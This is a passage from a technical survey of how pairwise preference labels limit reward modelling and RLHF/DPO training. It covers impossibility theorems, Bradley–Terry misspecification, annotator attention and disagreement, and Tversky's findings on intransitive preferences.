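where $\pi(y|x)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y$, and $r(x,y)$ is what that answer is worth. Adding a constant to every score for one prompt still changes nothing, but multiplying those scores does. If the scores for the date question double while the others stay the same, the date question counts for twice as much, and a different model may come out best.

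Labels that compare responses to the same prompt provide no information about that multiplier. Whitfill and Slocum prove that, even with any number of error-free labels of this kind, no algorithm can return the most preferred model for every possible preference and every set of feasible models. The proof needs only two models and two preferences. In the version below, which uses invented numbers, model 1 gives the true date in a clumsy letter, and model 2 makes up the date but writes a good letter.

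| | Better model | Value of the better answer to developer P | Value of the better answer to developer Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date question | Model 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Thank-you letter | Model 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Better overall | | Model 1 | Model 2 |

P and Q agree about which answer to each prompt is better, so they produce identical labels. An algorithm given those labels must return the same model for both developers, and that model is wrong for one of them. More labels would not help because P and Q would agree on those too.

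Whitfill and Slocum give an example in which two models are compared on three prompts. On one prompt, the first model corrects a critical medical error, an improvement worth 100. The second model gives slightly better answers to the other two prompts, and each improvement is worth 0.2. The second model wins two of the three comparisons, although the first is better by 99.6 in total.

The theorem rules out only an algorithm that is always right, so one that is nearly always right could still exist. To see whether real training involves such trade-offs, Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation prompts during a DPO run. The average loss fell, but 27% of the prompts ended with a higher loss than they started with. DPO normally starts with a copy of the frozen reference model, so every pair begins with a loss of log 2, and a higher loss means the model has moved towards the rejected answer relative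 to the chosen one.

Whitfill and Slocum interpret this as the model making arbitrary trade-offs between prompts. Ordinary error could explain it equally well, because these were validation prompts, and a model can fail on new examples when it has generalised badly or when the labels are noisy. Whitfill and Slocum's labellers agreed with one another only about 67% of the time. A better test would be to train on the prompts that got worse and see whether improving them harmed the others.

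### Choosing one strategy for many queries

*The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) examines how much worse the resulting model can be. It describes a language model as a set of circuits and a way of routing queries to them. A circuit is a method of producing an answer, such as solving a problem directly or checking each step. The model turns a query into an internal representation and uses it to select a circuit or a random mixture of circuits. In this description, pretraining creates the circuits, and post-training (the later stage that includes RLHF) changes only the routing.

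This simplification has some support. Zhao and colleagues cite evidence that base models already show the behaviours of reasoning models, and that reinforcement learning on a single example can work well. Capacity is limited because there are far fewer representations than queries, so the model has to treat many different queries alike.

The paper's simplest example has three queries, three circuits and only one representation, so the model must use the same circuit for every query. The table gives one set of values that fits it.

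| | Circuit A | Circuit B | Circuit C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Query 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Query 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Total value | 2 | 1 | 2.3 |
| Borda points | 4 | 2 | 3 |

Earlier work showed that standard RLHF in this kind of setting is equivalent to Borda count, a voting rule that here awards two points for first place, one for second and none for last. Circuit C has the highest total value, but Borda count selects A because C never comes first.

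No voting rule that uses only the rankings can solve this problem, because the right choice can change while the rankings stay the same. If C's values were 0.4, 0.4 and 0.5, all the rankings would be unchanged, but C's total would fall to 1.3 and A would be the right choice.

The general theorem covers any pretrained model and any training method that uses only comparisons. The comparisons may be unlimited and free of error, and the method may choose them as it goes along. If the number of queries is large enough, there is always some assignment of values for which

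$$\frac{\text{average value of the best achievable model}}{\text{average value of the trained model}} \geq c\sqrt{m},$$

where $m$ is the number of circuits and $c$ is a constant. A model with 100 times as many circuits therefore has a worst case at least 10 times as bad, as far as this bound goes. The result holds even if the values for each query add up to 1, so it doesn't depend on some queries having more total value at stake than others.

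The proof constructs a case in which the method fails:

1. Divide the queries into about $\sqrt{m}$ groups so that, however the model represents queries, each representation contains a similar mixture of groups. A random division can achieve this if there are enough queries.
2. Make a different circuit the best one for each group, and rank the remaining circuits in a fixed order.
3. Run the training method on these rankings. For each representation, the trained model must give at least one group's best circuit a low probability, because the probabilities add up to 1.
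4. Set the values so that, for queries in that group, nearly all the value comes from the neglected circuit. For other queries with the same representation, make the circuits almost equally good.

The last step changes none of the rankings, so the method would have produced the same model, but a better model would have used the neglected circuit. In the full version of the theorem, the guaranteed loss is smaller when the model can distinguish more of the queries.

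Zhao and colleagues suggest that backtracking, in which a model stops to check and correct its reasoning, is a real strategy of the same type as circuit C. It makes answers to easy problems longer but can help the model solve hard ones. They had Gemini 2.0 Pro choose between two correct answers, one with backtracking and one without. On mathematics problems, it chose the direct answer 78% of the time with standard labelling instructions and 94% with minimal instructions. When they compared the shortest answer of each kind to reduce the effect of length, the figures were 72% and 78%. The preference was weaker on LiveBench, a separate benchmark, at 52% to 41% with standard instructions.

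Every answer in the test was correct, so the test excluded cases in which backtracking prevents a mistake. It shows that comparisons can penalise a habit whose benefits appear in cases the comparisons leave out. But the labels came from a language model instead of human annotators, and Zhao and colleagues did not train a model on them to see whether its reasoning got worse.

The theorem also applies only when comparisons are the sole source of information. Zhao and colleagues note, based on earlier work on voting, that asking a small number of questions about the size of a preference can keep the loss within a constant factor. The number of questions needed grows with the square of the logarithm of the number of circuits.

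### When the loss comes from disagreement

The ratio in that theorem is known as distortion, a term from the study of voting. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, use it to study a different problem, in which people disagree about the answers to a single prompt. Each user assigns each answer a value $u$ between 0 and 1, and prefers answer $x$ to answer $y$ with probability $\sigma(\beta(u(x)-u(y)))$. A larger $\beta$ means that users choose their favourite more reliably. (It is unrelated to the $\beta$ in DPO.)

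Suppose that $\beta = 5$ and that 20% of users value answer $a$ at 1 and every other answer at 0. The remaining 80% value $a$ at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. A user in the minority picks $a$ over a rival 99% of the time, and a user in the majority picks the rival 62% of the time. Overall, $a$ wins almost exactly half its comparisons. The rivals also tie with one another, so the win rates don't show that $a$ has a higher average value (0.20) than each rival (0.08).

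The minority care ten times as much, but they move the win rate only about four times as far from one half, because the logistic curve flattens at its ends. If each user provides one comparison and there are many answers, Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}},$$

which is about 2.5 when $\beta = 5$. A method called Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a model that holds its own against any permitted rival, achieves this bound. RLHF and DPO do worse. For large $\beta$, their distortion can be about twice as high even without a limit on drift from the starting model, and with such a limit it can grow exponentially in $\beta$.

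This loss depends on disagreement between annotators. Gölz and colleagues point out that if one person compared each pair many times, the Bradley–Terry model would recover that person's values and the distortion would disappear. They also assume that the model being trained can choose the best mixture of answers for each prompt, so improvements to different prompts never compete. Hiring a single annotator would therefore remove the problem they describe, but not the one in the other two papers. Giving the model unlimited capacity would remove the problem in those two papers, but not the one Gölz and colleagues describe.

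### Can choice frequencies reveal strength?

The main versions of the two impossibility theorems assume that an annotator always makes the same choice when shown the same pair. Defenders of pairwise labels can reply that real choices vary, and that the variation carries information about how strong a preference is.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, developers P and Q would no longer produce the same data. P would choose the true date 99% of the time and the better letter 73% of the time, and for Q these percentages would be swapped. Given enough labels, a reward model could distinguish the two developers.

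Whitfill and Slocum object that most datasets contain only one label for each pair, which is not enough to estimate how often people prefer one answer to the other. However, Sun and colleagues prove that a neural network trained on pairwise labels can recover the true differences in reward even when each answer appears in only one comparison. Their proof assumes that reward varies smoothly with a numerical representation of the text, and that annotators' errors follow the same logistic distribution for every pair. The lack of repeated labels is therefore not a decisive objection, although a rare medical question may have few similar examples to learn from.

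Simulations in *ResponseRank* partly support the reply. Reward models trained only on choices predicted gaps in value that correlated with the true gaps, so they learned something about the relative size of preferences, though less than models that also used simulated response times. However, the simulated annotators wavered more when two options were close in value, and real annotators may not always do this.

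Whitfill and Slocum's stronger objection is that how often annotators choose the better answer shows how reliably they recognise it, not how much better it is. Suppose the answers in one pair differ only in an obvious spelling mistake, while in another pair one answer gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerous advice. Annotators would choose the better answer nearly 100% of the time in both pairs, so the Bradley–Terry model would assign both improvements about the same size. More labels would only confirm the error. If annotators often miss a subtle but dangerous mistake, the estimated improvement from correcting it will be too small.

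The same problem affects whole categories of prompts. Suppose an improvement to a piece of code and an improvement to a poem are equally valuable, but annotators recognise the better code 95% of the time and the better poem 73% of the time. The model will give the better code a lead of about 3 and the better poem a lead of about 1. Training will then give up almost three such improvements to poems to gain one such improvement to code.

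Large differences are hard to measure even if the Bradley–Terry model is correct. When the better answer has a lead of 5, the worse one wins about once in 150 comparisons. When the lead is 10, it wins about once in 22,000. Distinguishing these leads would take a great many similar pairs. Sun and colleagues find the same weakness in their error bound, which has $p(1-p)$ in the denominator, where $p$ is roughly the probability of the choice. Because $p(1-p)$ is about 25 times smaller at 99% than at 50%, they recommend comparing answers of similar quality. Developers most need to know how much grave errors matter, but these errors tend to produce lopsided choices, which provide the least information about the size of a difference.

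Zhao and colleagues add a further difficulty, which concerns the link between values and choices. Suppose people choose an answer worth $u$ over one worth $v$ with probability

$$\frac{u}{u+v}.$$

Answers worth 1 and 0.1 then produce the same frequencies as answers worth 0.01 and 0.001, although the difference between the first two is 100 times larger. Zhao and colleagues prove that the worst-case loss under this rule grows at least in proportion to the number of circuits. This is faster than the square-root growth in their main theorem because the values for each query no longer have to add up to 1.

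The rule is also a Bradley–Terry model, with scores equal to the logarithms of the values. A reward model fitted to such choices would recover these logarithms plus an unknown constant for each prompt. Exponentiating the scores to recover the values turns that constant into an unknown multiplier, which is the missing information in Whitfill and Slocum's theorem. We cannot tell from choice frequencies within a prompt whether value corresponds to the score or to its exponential, because both fit the data equally well.

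Whitfill and Slocum also compare Bradley–Terry scores with direct judgements of strength, by asking labellers how much they would pay for each improvement. They report that the distribution of these amounts is more peaked than a logistic distribution, and treat this as evidence against the Bradley–Terry model. This result does not count against the model, because the model assumes a logistic distribution only for the random part of each choice, not for the sizes of improvements across a dataset.

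In a more relevant check, they found that a model trained on the stated amounts predicted those amounts on held-out data with a 56% lower mean squared error than a model trained on winner-loser labels. Some advantage is unsurprising, since the first model was trained on the quantity it had to predict. The result still suggests that scores inferred from choices are a poor substitute for the strengths people state when asked directly.

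Training may discard information about how strongly people prefer one answer to another, even when the scores reflect it correctly. GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, scores several answers to a prompt, subtracts the mean from each score and divides by the standard deviation. A prompt whose answers differ slightly in score can therefore influence training as much as one whose answers differ greatly. *GOPO* (2026) replaces the scores with ranks because the underlying labels give only an order. This avoids relying on doubtful magnitudes, but ranks do not show which prompt matters more.

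### If the same weights apply to every prompt

The impossibility proofs allow a developer to value each prompt separately. If the developer instead judges every answer by the same weighted sum of attributes, labels that compare answers to the same prompt become much more informative.

Suppose the true date improves honesty by 4 points and the better letter improves fluency by 3. The developer needs to know whether $4w_h$ is greater than $3w_f$. In the earlier bridge example, the annotator chose an answer that was 4 points more honest and 3 points less fluent, which implies that $4w_h > 3w_f$. If the same weights apply everywhere, this one label also shows that the true date is a bigger improvement than the better letter, even though those answers are to two other prompts.

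If the choice were between one date and two letters, the developer would need to know whether $4w_h > 6w_f$, and a different pair could show that. With enough varied pairs, the labels determine the ratios between the weights, and therefore the relative value of every improvement. P and Q could not then agree on all the labels and still disagree about the models. Zhao and colleagues' proof would also fail, because it sets the values for each query after the training method has produced a model.

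Whitfill and Slocum reject the assumption that preferences are the same for every prompt as implausible. Shared attribute weights are a weaker assumption, but they have a similar weakness. A wrong date for a bridge and a wrong dose of a drug might both score 1 out of 5 for honesty, although the second error is far more serious. One way to represent this is to keep the weights the same but multiply them by a number $s(x)$ for the stakes of each prompt:

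$$r(x,y) = s(x)\,\big(w \cdot a(x,y)\big),$$

where $a(x,y)$ lists the answer's attribute scores. Since $s(x)$ is positive and applies to both answers in a pair, it never changes which one is better. Error-free labels could therefore reveal exactly how a person trades honesty against fluency, and still provide no information about whether the drug question matters more than the bridge question. Whitfill and Slocum's result survives in this narrower form.

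A developer could try to remove the multiplier by treating potential harm as another attribute, so that the wrong dose loses more points than the wrong date. The conditions for identifying weights would then apply to harm as well, so the dataset would need pairs in which the less harmful answer is worse in some other respect.

### How large is the loss in practice?

Zhao and colleagues prove that a severe loss is possible for every pretrained model, but their proof uses values chosen to make the method fail. The theorem does not show how often real preferences resemble those values. It also cannot be used to calculate the loss for a particular model, because the bound contains an unknown constant and researchers have no agreed way to count circuits.

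A small experiment by Whitfill and Slocum comes closer to measuring the typical loss. Labellers compared answers to three prompts and stated which of two models they preferred overall, given that the models differed only in their answers to those prompts. Across 401 cases, DPO favoured a model the labeller preferred, or liked equally, 83% of the time. A version of DPO that used stated preference strengths did so 90% of the time. Missing information about strength accounted for about 7 of DPO's 17 percentage points of error. The other 10 or so points remained even when strengths were available, perhaps because the labellers' judgements were noisy or inconsistent.

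Three prompts are too few to show what happens in a full training run, where the result depends on how the important improvements are divided between the models. If either model is equally likely to make them, they will tend to cancel out, and counting wins will usually identify the better model. The count becomes misleading when one model's wins are consistently more important. Suppose one model writes better on 90 prompts and another corrects factual errors on 10. The first wins the count, but the second is better overall if a factual correction is worth more than nine improvements in style.

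## Can more comparisons or a better statistical model remove the ambiguity?

Collecting more pairwise labels makes the estimated win rates more precise, but once a developer knows every win rate exactly, more labels of the same kind add nothing. Replacing the Bradley–Terry model with a more flexible one does not add information either, because every statistical model has to work from the same win rates. At that point, a different model can help only by adding an assumption that excludes some of the explanations that fit those win rates.

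### What Bradley–Terry training finds when its assumption is false

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the win rates instead of assuming a model. For a prompt $x$, let $p(y \succ y' \mid x)$ be the true share of labels that favour $y$ over $y'$. They prove that the Bradley–Terry training loss equals

$$C + Z\;\mathbb{E}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(y \succ y' \mid x)\;\big\|\;\sigma(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))\big)\Big],$$

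where $C$ and $Z$ do not depend on the scores. The average runs over pairs in proportion to how often the dataset compares them. The term inside it, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the predicted win rate is from the true one and is zero only when they match. Training therefore looks for the closest set of win rates that a single score per answer can produce. If the Bradley–Terry model is true, these are the real win rates. If it is false, more data brings the fit closer to the best approximation, which still differs from the truth.

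In a simulation, Pukdee and colleagues altered a set of Bradley–Terry win rates so that no scores could reproduce them, while keeping the best-fitting scores the same. As the number of labels rose from 128 to 131,072, the average error in the predicted win rates fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points on the original data, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 on the altered data. The fitted scores approached the same values in both cases, so a shortage of labels does not explain the remaining gap.

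Pukdee and colleagues also give a condition under which the Bradley–Terry model holds. If a developer draws winners from one pool of answers and losers from another, independently of each other, some score always fits the win rates. That score is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's frequency among the winners to its frequency among the losers. Writing each good answer by editing the bad one in the same pair breaks the condition. They treat this as a warning sign, but the model can still hold.

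The choice of pairs can matter as much as their number. Pukdee and colleagues define a measure of how well a dataset's comparisons cover the differences that matter in later use. For a linear reward model, it is the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix, which is zero when the comparisons fail the rank condition for identifying weights. They trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback prompts. Accuracy was 82% with UltraFeedback's own pairs, 78% with pairs from SHP, and 74% to 75% with pairs from two datasets that emphasise safety. SHP had much better coverage than the two safety datasets, but it also had better coverage than UltraFeedback, so coverage did not predict the full order.

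Even a perfect fit to the win rates shows only that one score per answer can summarise the choices. Four papers from 2025 and 2026 each add a hidden quantity to the model and examine whether win rates can reveal it. Their theorems concern correlations between answers, annotators' attention, the variability of judgements and the reasons for disagreement, but not attribute weights. Some are more relevant to trade-offs than others.

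### Answers that appeal to the same people

Suppose a prompt has two cautious answers, A and B, and one fluent answer, C. Someone who likes A will probably like B too. The Bradley–Terry model cannot represent this, because it treats the random part of each answer's value as independent of the others. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) studies a model that can represent it. In this model, the answers' values follow a joint normal distribution, with a mean for each answer and a covariance for each pair, and a person picks the answer with the highest value at that moment.

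If all answers have the same mean value and no two are always valued identically, every pair splits evenly, whatever the correlations. The table compares two such cases in which all answers also have the same variance.

| | Values all independent | A and B valued almost alike, C independent |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate in every pair | 50% | 50% |
| A is the best of three | 33% | about 25% |
| B is the best of three | 33% | about 25% |
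| C is the best of three | 33% | about 50% |

Equal means are the extreme case, but the ambiguity also arises when the means differ. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that, for three or more answers, infinitely many combinations of means and covariances produce the same pairwise win rates. With three answers there are only three win rates, but the model has four free numbers even after fixing the arbitrary zero and unit. The means are therefore uncertain as well as the correlations, because a larger average gap between two answers can be offset by larger variation in that gap.

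Asking people to choose the best of three answers removes the ambiguity. The argument has three steps:

1. Take the probability that B beats C, and subtract the probability that B is the best of A, B and C. What remains is the probability of the full ranking A, B, C. The same subtraction gives the probabilities of all six rankings.
2. Only differences in value affect choices, so three answers can be drawn as a plane, which the six rankings divide into six wedges. After a rescaling that makes the variation equal in every direction, the pairwise win rates fix the distance from the distribution's centre to each dividing line, and the probabilities of the wedges fix the angles between the lines.
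3. These distances and angles determine the means and covariances. For a larger set of answers, overlapping groups of three link the results together.

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues tested this by predicting which of two items a person would prefer, given the person's ranking of four others. In simulations with equal means and strong correlations, a model fitted to pairwise choices was right 50% of the time, no better than chance, and one fitted to three-way choices was right 79% of the time. When the means also differed, both reached 95%. On real judgements of jokes, films and sushi, three-way data improved the correlated model by up to five percentage points, but that model still beat one without correlations by at most two points. In those datasets, knowing which items were popular was enough for most predictions.

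The method would also be hard to apply if each chatbot answer were treated as a separate item. The number of choices required grows with the square of the number of answers, and the guarantee contains a factor of at least $6^{24}$, which makes it impractical for choosing a sample size. New answers rarely repeat old ones, so a developer would need to use a model to predict correlations from the text, as Cherapanamjeri and colleagues did for some of the films.

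These correlations are relevant to trade-offs if they come from attributes. For example, people who value honesty highly will tend to rate all honest answers highly. A developer who knows the attribute scores could use a narrower model, in which variation in the attribute weights produces all the correlations. With three attributes, that model has only eight free parameters, however many answers there are. Comparisons can generally identify them if the differences in attribute scores vary enough from pair to pair, unless the average weights are all zero. The theorem does not rule this out, because it assumes the correlations can follow any pattern.

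### Differences that annotators fail to notice

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, gives a formal version of Whitfill and Slocum's objection that choice frequencies depend on how easily people recognise the better answer:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = h + k\,\Delta.$$

Here $p$ is the chance of choosing the first answer, and $\Delta$ is how much better that answer is on full reflection. The multiplier $k$ is the attention the pair receives, and $h$ is a default, such as a habit of picking the longer or the first-listed answer. With $h = 0$, a win rate of 73% (log-odds of 1) could come from $\Delta = 1$ and $k = 1$, or from $\Delta = 3$ and $k = 1/3$. It could also come from $\Delta = 0$ and $h = 1$.

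Xing proves that for any scores and any amounts of attention, some set of defaults reproduces all the win rates exactly. Without defaults, the majority in each pair favours the better answer, but how much better it is remains unknown, because any scores that put each pair in the right order fit the data if attention can vary.

An example from the paper, worked out here for one strength of preference, shows what Bradley–Terry training can produce from such data. Answers A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0, and there are no defaults. Annotators can easily see the difference between B and C but find the other differences hard to see.

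| Pair | True lead | Attention | Actual win rate | Win rate under the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
| A over C | 2 | 0.2 | 60% | 73% |
| B over C | 1 | 2.0 | 88% | 75% |

With equal numbers of labels on each pair, the fitted scores are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C. The model ranks B first, although most annotators prefer A to each of the others. Because the fit gives more weight to pairs with more labels, doubling the labels on only the A-B pair would make A rank first. The ranking therefore depends on how the developer sampled the pairs.

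A developer can sometimes detect this distortion. If a single score explains the choices, the log-odds around any loop of answers add up to zero. In the example, going from A to B to C and back to A gives $0.4 + 2.0 - 0.4 = 2.0$. Xing looked for loops with nonzero sums in 15,001 votes between 32 language models on Chatbot Arena. No score could explain 4.2% of the variation. Chance alone would produce 2.5% on average, and would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time. The effect on prediction was tiny, at 0.0034 bits per vote before any correction for noise. Counting ties as half a win for each side weakened the result enough that chance could plausibly explain it ($p = 0.06$). The votes pool many people and prompts, so the loops could reflect differences among those people and prompts instead of limited attention.

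The loop test cannot detect a consistent taste for a style. If every concise answer gets the same bonus, the Bradley–Terry model fits perfectly and includes the bonus in the score. Xing's model gives an undistorted reward only when attention is equal for all pairs and there are no defaults. The fitted scores are then the true scores multiplied by a constant.

Of the four results, this one comes closest to addressing attribute trade-offs. Xing's multiplier applies to a whole pair, but annotators may also notice some attributes more readily than others. If an annotator gives honesty a weight of 0.6 but differences in honesty affect their choices only a third as much as they would with full attention, the labels will look like those of a fully attentive annotator whose weight is 0.2. Better-designed pairs would not distinguish these two annotators, because choices depend only on the product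 of weight and attention. A developer who trained on these labels would undervalue honesty, and checking against more labels from the same annotator would not reveal the error.

Measuring attention requires comparisons whose true difference is known. Xing analyses one such experiment, in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. Because the experimenters had set the angles, the sensitivity of each person's choices could be calculated, and it varied sixfold between people. The equivalent for chatbot answers would be to insert errors of known seriousness and see how often annotators object to them.

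Xing also recommends recording response times. In the experiment, a choice contained almost no information about the size of a difference (0.0001 bits), while the response time contained 0.035 bits. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. These results are weaker evidence for alignment training, because anyone who looked at the bars could see the whole difference. An annotator who never suspects that a date is invented may choose quickly, and the comparison would then look easy from the response time.

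### Judgements that vary more for some answers than others

In the model from *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, which gives each answer a mean score and a noise level, or spread, the first answer wins with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{r_1 - r_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}}\right),$$

where $r$ is the mean, $s$ is the spread and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

Pairwise comparisons cannot determine the overall scale of these numbers. This would do little harm if one scale applied to every prompt, but both answers in a pair share a prompt, so the scale can differ between prompts without changing any win rate. For example, a win rate of 69% fits both a gap of 1 with a combined spread of 2 and a gap of 0.5 with a combined spread of 1. The more flexible model therefore leaves the relative importance of prompts undetermined, as in the two theorems on preference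 strength. The Bradley–Terry model avoids the ambiguity by assuming the same amount of noise everywhere, which pairwise labels cannot confirm.

The proposed remedy is to ask whether each answer clears two fixed standards of quality, such as "acceptable" and "good". Let the standards sit at $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$, and let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the shares of judgements that place the answer above them. With $z_k = \Phi^{-1}(q_k)$, the spread and mean are

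$$s = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad r = \tau_1 + s\,z_1.$$

Suppose the standards for "acceptable" and "good" are 0 and 2, and 84% of judgements call an answer acceptable while 16% call it good. Then $z_1$ is about 1 and $z_2$ about −1, so the mean and spread are both about 1. If both were 2, all the pairwise win rates could stay the same and 84% of judgements would still call the answer acceptable, but 50% would call it good.

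These formulas use no comparisons. The thresholds remove the ambiguity by bringing back absolute judgements, so annotators must again keep to one standard. If annotators hold poems to a stricter standard of "good" than code, the scores for poems and code will not be on the same scale.

In the paper's tests on real data, the researchers set the two thresholds at fixed quantiles of scores from an existing reward model or from DeepSeek models acting as judges, rather than using human threshold labels. With a 3-billion-parameter model trained on the HelpSteer3 dataset, accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench was 79.4% for Bradley–Terry training, 78.7% for means and spreads without thresholds, and 79.9% to 83.8% with thresholds. The version with thresholds also performed better when used to train a language model by reinforcement learning.

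The threshold labels carried information from stronger models that the Bradley–Terry baseline did not receive, so part of that gain may be unrelated to identification. The gains were also uneven. On a second benchmark, PPE-P, models trained on the MultiPref dataset with thresholds from the reward model scored 56.3%, compared with 59.3% for Bradley–Terry training.

### Why annotators split

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* drops the assumption of scores and examines what a divided vote can reveal about the annotators. Each annotator may prefer the first answer, prefer the second, or have no preference. When they are forced to choose, those with no preference pick at random. Three very different groups of annotators then produce the same even split.

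| | Choose the first answer | Make the same choice when asked again | Use a "no preference" button if offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers between the two | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two equal camps with firm preferences | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The right response differs in each case. A developer might average out the wavering, offer each camp a different answer, or ask the third group a better question. But the developer cannot tell which response is appropriate from anonymous two-way labels, however many there are.

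The last two columns show the extra data that would remove the ambiguity. Asking the same people twice shows how much of the disagreement is lasting. If two different annotators disagree more often than one annotator disagrees with themselves, the excess measures firm differences between people. A "no preference" button shows how many people have no preference. The paper proves that each kind of extra data identifies one missing quantity and that a developer needs both kinds to identify everything in the model.

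The more lopsided the vote, the fewer annotators can be without a preference. When an answer wins 70% of its labels, as many as 60% of annotators may have no preference, but when it wins 95%, at most 10% can have none. These limits hold only if annotators without a preference choose at random. If they tend to pick the longer answer, it can win even when more people prefer the shorter one. Suppose 15% of annotators prefer the longer answer, 35% prefer the shorter one, and the other 50% have no preference and pick the longer. The longer answer then wins 65% of the labels, although more than twice as many people prefer the shorter one.

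This method's 95% guarantee for a single pair of answers requires about 61,000 ordinary labels, 15,000 repeated ones and 1,000 with a "no preference" option, if both quantities are at least 0.1 away from the developer's cutoffs. In simulations with clearly separated cases, 512 ordinary labels and no more than 64 of each other kind were enough. Most datasets contain only one label per pair, so a developer would have to pool similar pairs or study a small sample.

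This theorem concerns the sources of disagreement, not attribute weights. Repeated labels would look the same whether two firm camps weighed honesty and fluency differently or understood the prompt differently. One extension does touch on trade-offs. A single "no preference" button combines people who find two answers equally good with people who cannot choose because the attributes conflict (incomparability). With separate buttons, a developer could measure how common each case is.

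### What a richer representation of answers can fix

A reward model first turns each answer into a list of numbers, called a representation, and then computes a score from that list. If the representation leaves out whether a date is invented, the score cannot depend on it. A more detailed representation looks like an obvious improvement, but Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, argue that it also has a cost. They split the reward model's avoidable error into two parts:

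$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar p \,\|\, \tilde p)\big]}_{\text{embedding loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tilde p \,\|\, \sigma(\Delta r))\big]}_{\text{agreement cost}}.$$

Here $\bar p$ is the win rate among all annotators, $\tilde p$ is the average win rate over pairs with the same representation, and $\Delta r$ is the difference between the two scores. The embedding loss comes from treating different answers as the same. The agreement cost arises when no single score can fit the remaining win rates.

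Attributes can produce the second kind of error even if every annotator has clear priorities. For example, three annotators might each care about only one attribute when comparing three answers with the scores below.

| | Honesty | Instruction following | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Answer B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Answer C | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Two of the three annotators prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Dong and colleagues use a cycle with the same win rates as their example. A representation that cannot distinguish the answers hides the cycle, so the agreement cost is zero and the embedding loss is about 0.057 per pair, in natural-log units. A representation that distinguishes all three has no embedding loss, but the best single score rates them equally, so the agreement cost is also about 0.057 per pair.

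The total error is therefore the same in this example. More generally, if the richer representation keeps everything in the simpler one, its total error can't be higher with unlimited data, because the best possible scoring rule can ignore the additions. But Dong and colleagues found that the total was often lowest for a representation of intermediate size, both in simulations and in data on jokes and sushi. The decomposition alone cannot explain this result. It may be due to limited data, imperfect fitting, or the limit their theory places on how far apart two scores can be.

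The decomposition shows which errors a better reward model can remove. A model that overlooks honesty can improve with a representation that captures it. When the combined preferences of annotators with different priorities form a cycle, no representation will help as long as the model must give each answer one score for everybody. If all the labels come from one person whose choices fit a single score, the agreement cost can fall to zero, and the only drawback of a richer representation is the extra data it may need.

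## Do people have fixed trade-offs for the comparisons to reveal?

Inferring attribute weights from choices works only if people apply the same weights to every choice. Psychologists have tested that assumption since the 1960s and found that people's trade-offs can shift with the options they are shown and the kind of question they answer. If annotators behave the same way, a developer with plenty of pairwise labels and accurate attribute scores could still recover weights that hold only for one kind of pair or question.

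### Choices that run in a circle

Suppose an annotator cares most about honesty but doubts their ability to judge small differences in it. So if two answers differ by more than one point in honesty, they pick the more honest one; otherwise they pick the more fluent one.

| | Honesty | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 3 | 5 |
| Answer B | 4 | 3 |
| Answer C | 5 | 1 |

They pick A over B and B over C because honesty differs by only one point in each pair, but they pick C over A because it differs by two. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. Choosing A over B implies that a point of honesty is worth less than two points of fluency, but choosing C over A implies that it is worth more.

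Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, designed two experiments around this kind of rule. In one, people chose between five gambles whose chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24 as the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00. Each card showed the chance as the black part of a disc, without a number, so small differences were hard to see. Tversky screened 18 Harvard undergraduates, kept the eight whose choices suggested a cycle, and had them judge every pair 20 times over five weekly sessions.

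Six of the eight participants made cyclic choices, and random variation was an unlikely explanation for five of them (p < 0.05). The gambles, labelled A to E, ran from the largest prize to the best chance of winning. One participant chose A over B 75% of the time, B over C 85%, C over D 80% and D over E 85%, but chose E over A 85% of the time.

The other experiment described hypothetical college applicants by percentile ranks for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skill. Tversky screened 36 students, kept 15, and tailored the applicants to the size of the ability difference that each student seemed to ignore. The students picked the less able applicant in 140 of 180 choices when the two were close in ability, but in only 2 of 45 when they came from opposite ends of the range. None of the students realised that their choices formed cycles. One student called the rule "a reasonable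 way to make choices" when Tversky explained it.

People can produce cycles even if they take every attribute into account. Tversky considers someone who compares two options attribute by attribute and prefers $x$ to $y$ when

$$\sum_i \phi_i\big(u_i(x_i) - u_i(y_i)\big) > 0.$$

Here $u_i$ is the value of an option's level on attribute $i$, and the function $\phi_i$ determines how much a difference in that value counts. If every $\phi_i$ is a straight line, the rule reduces to a sum of separate values, one per attribute. Tversky proves that with three or more attributes, this is the only case in which cycles are impossible. So if a large gap in honesty counts for more than twice as much as a gap half its size, some of the possible options will form a cycle.

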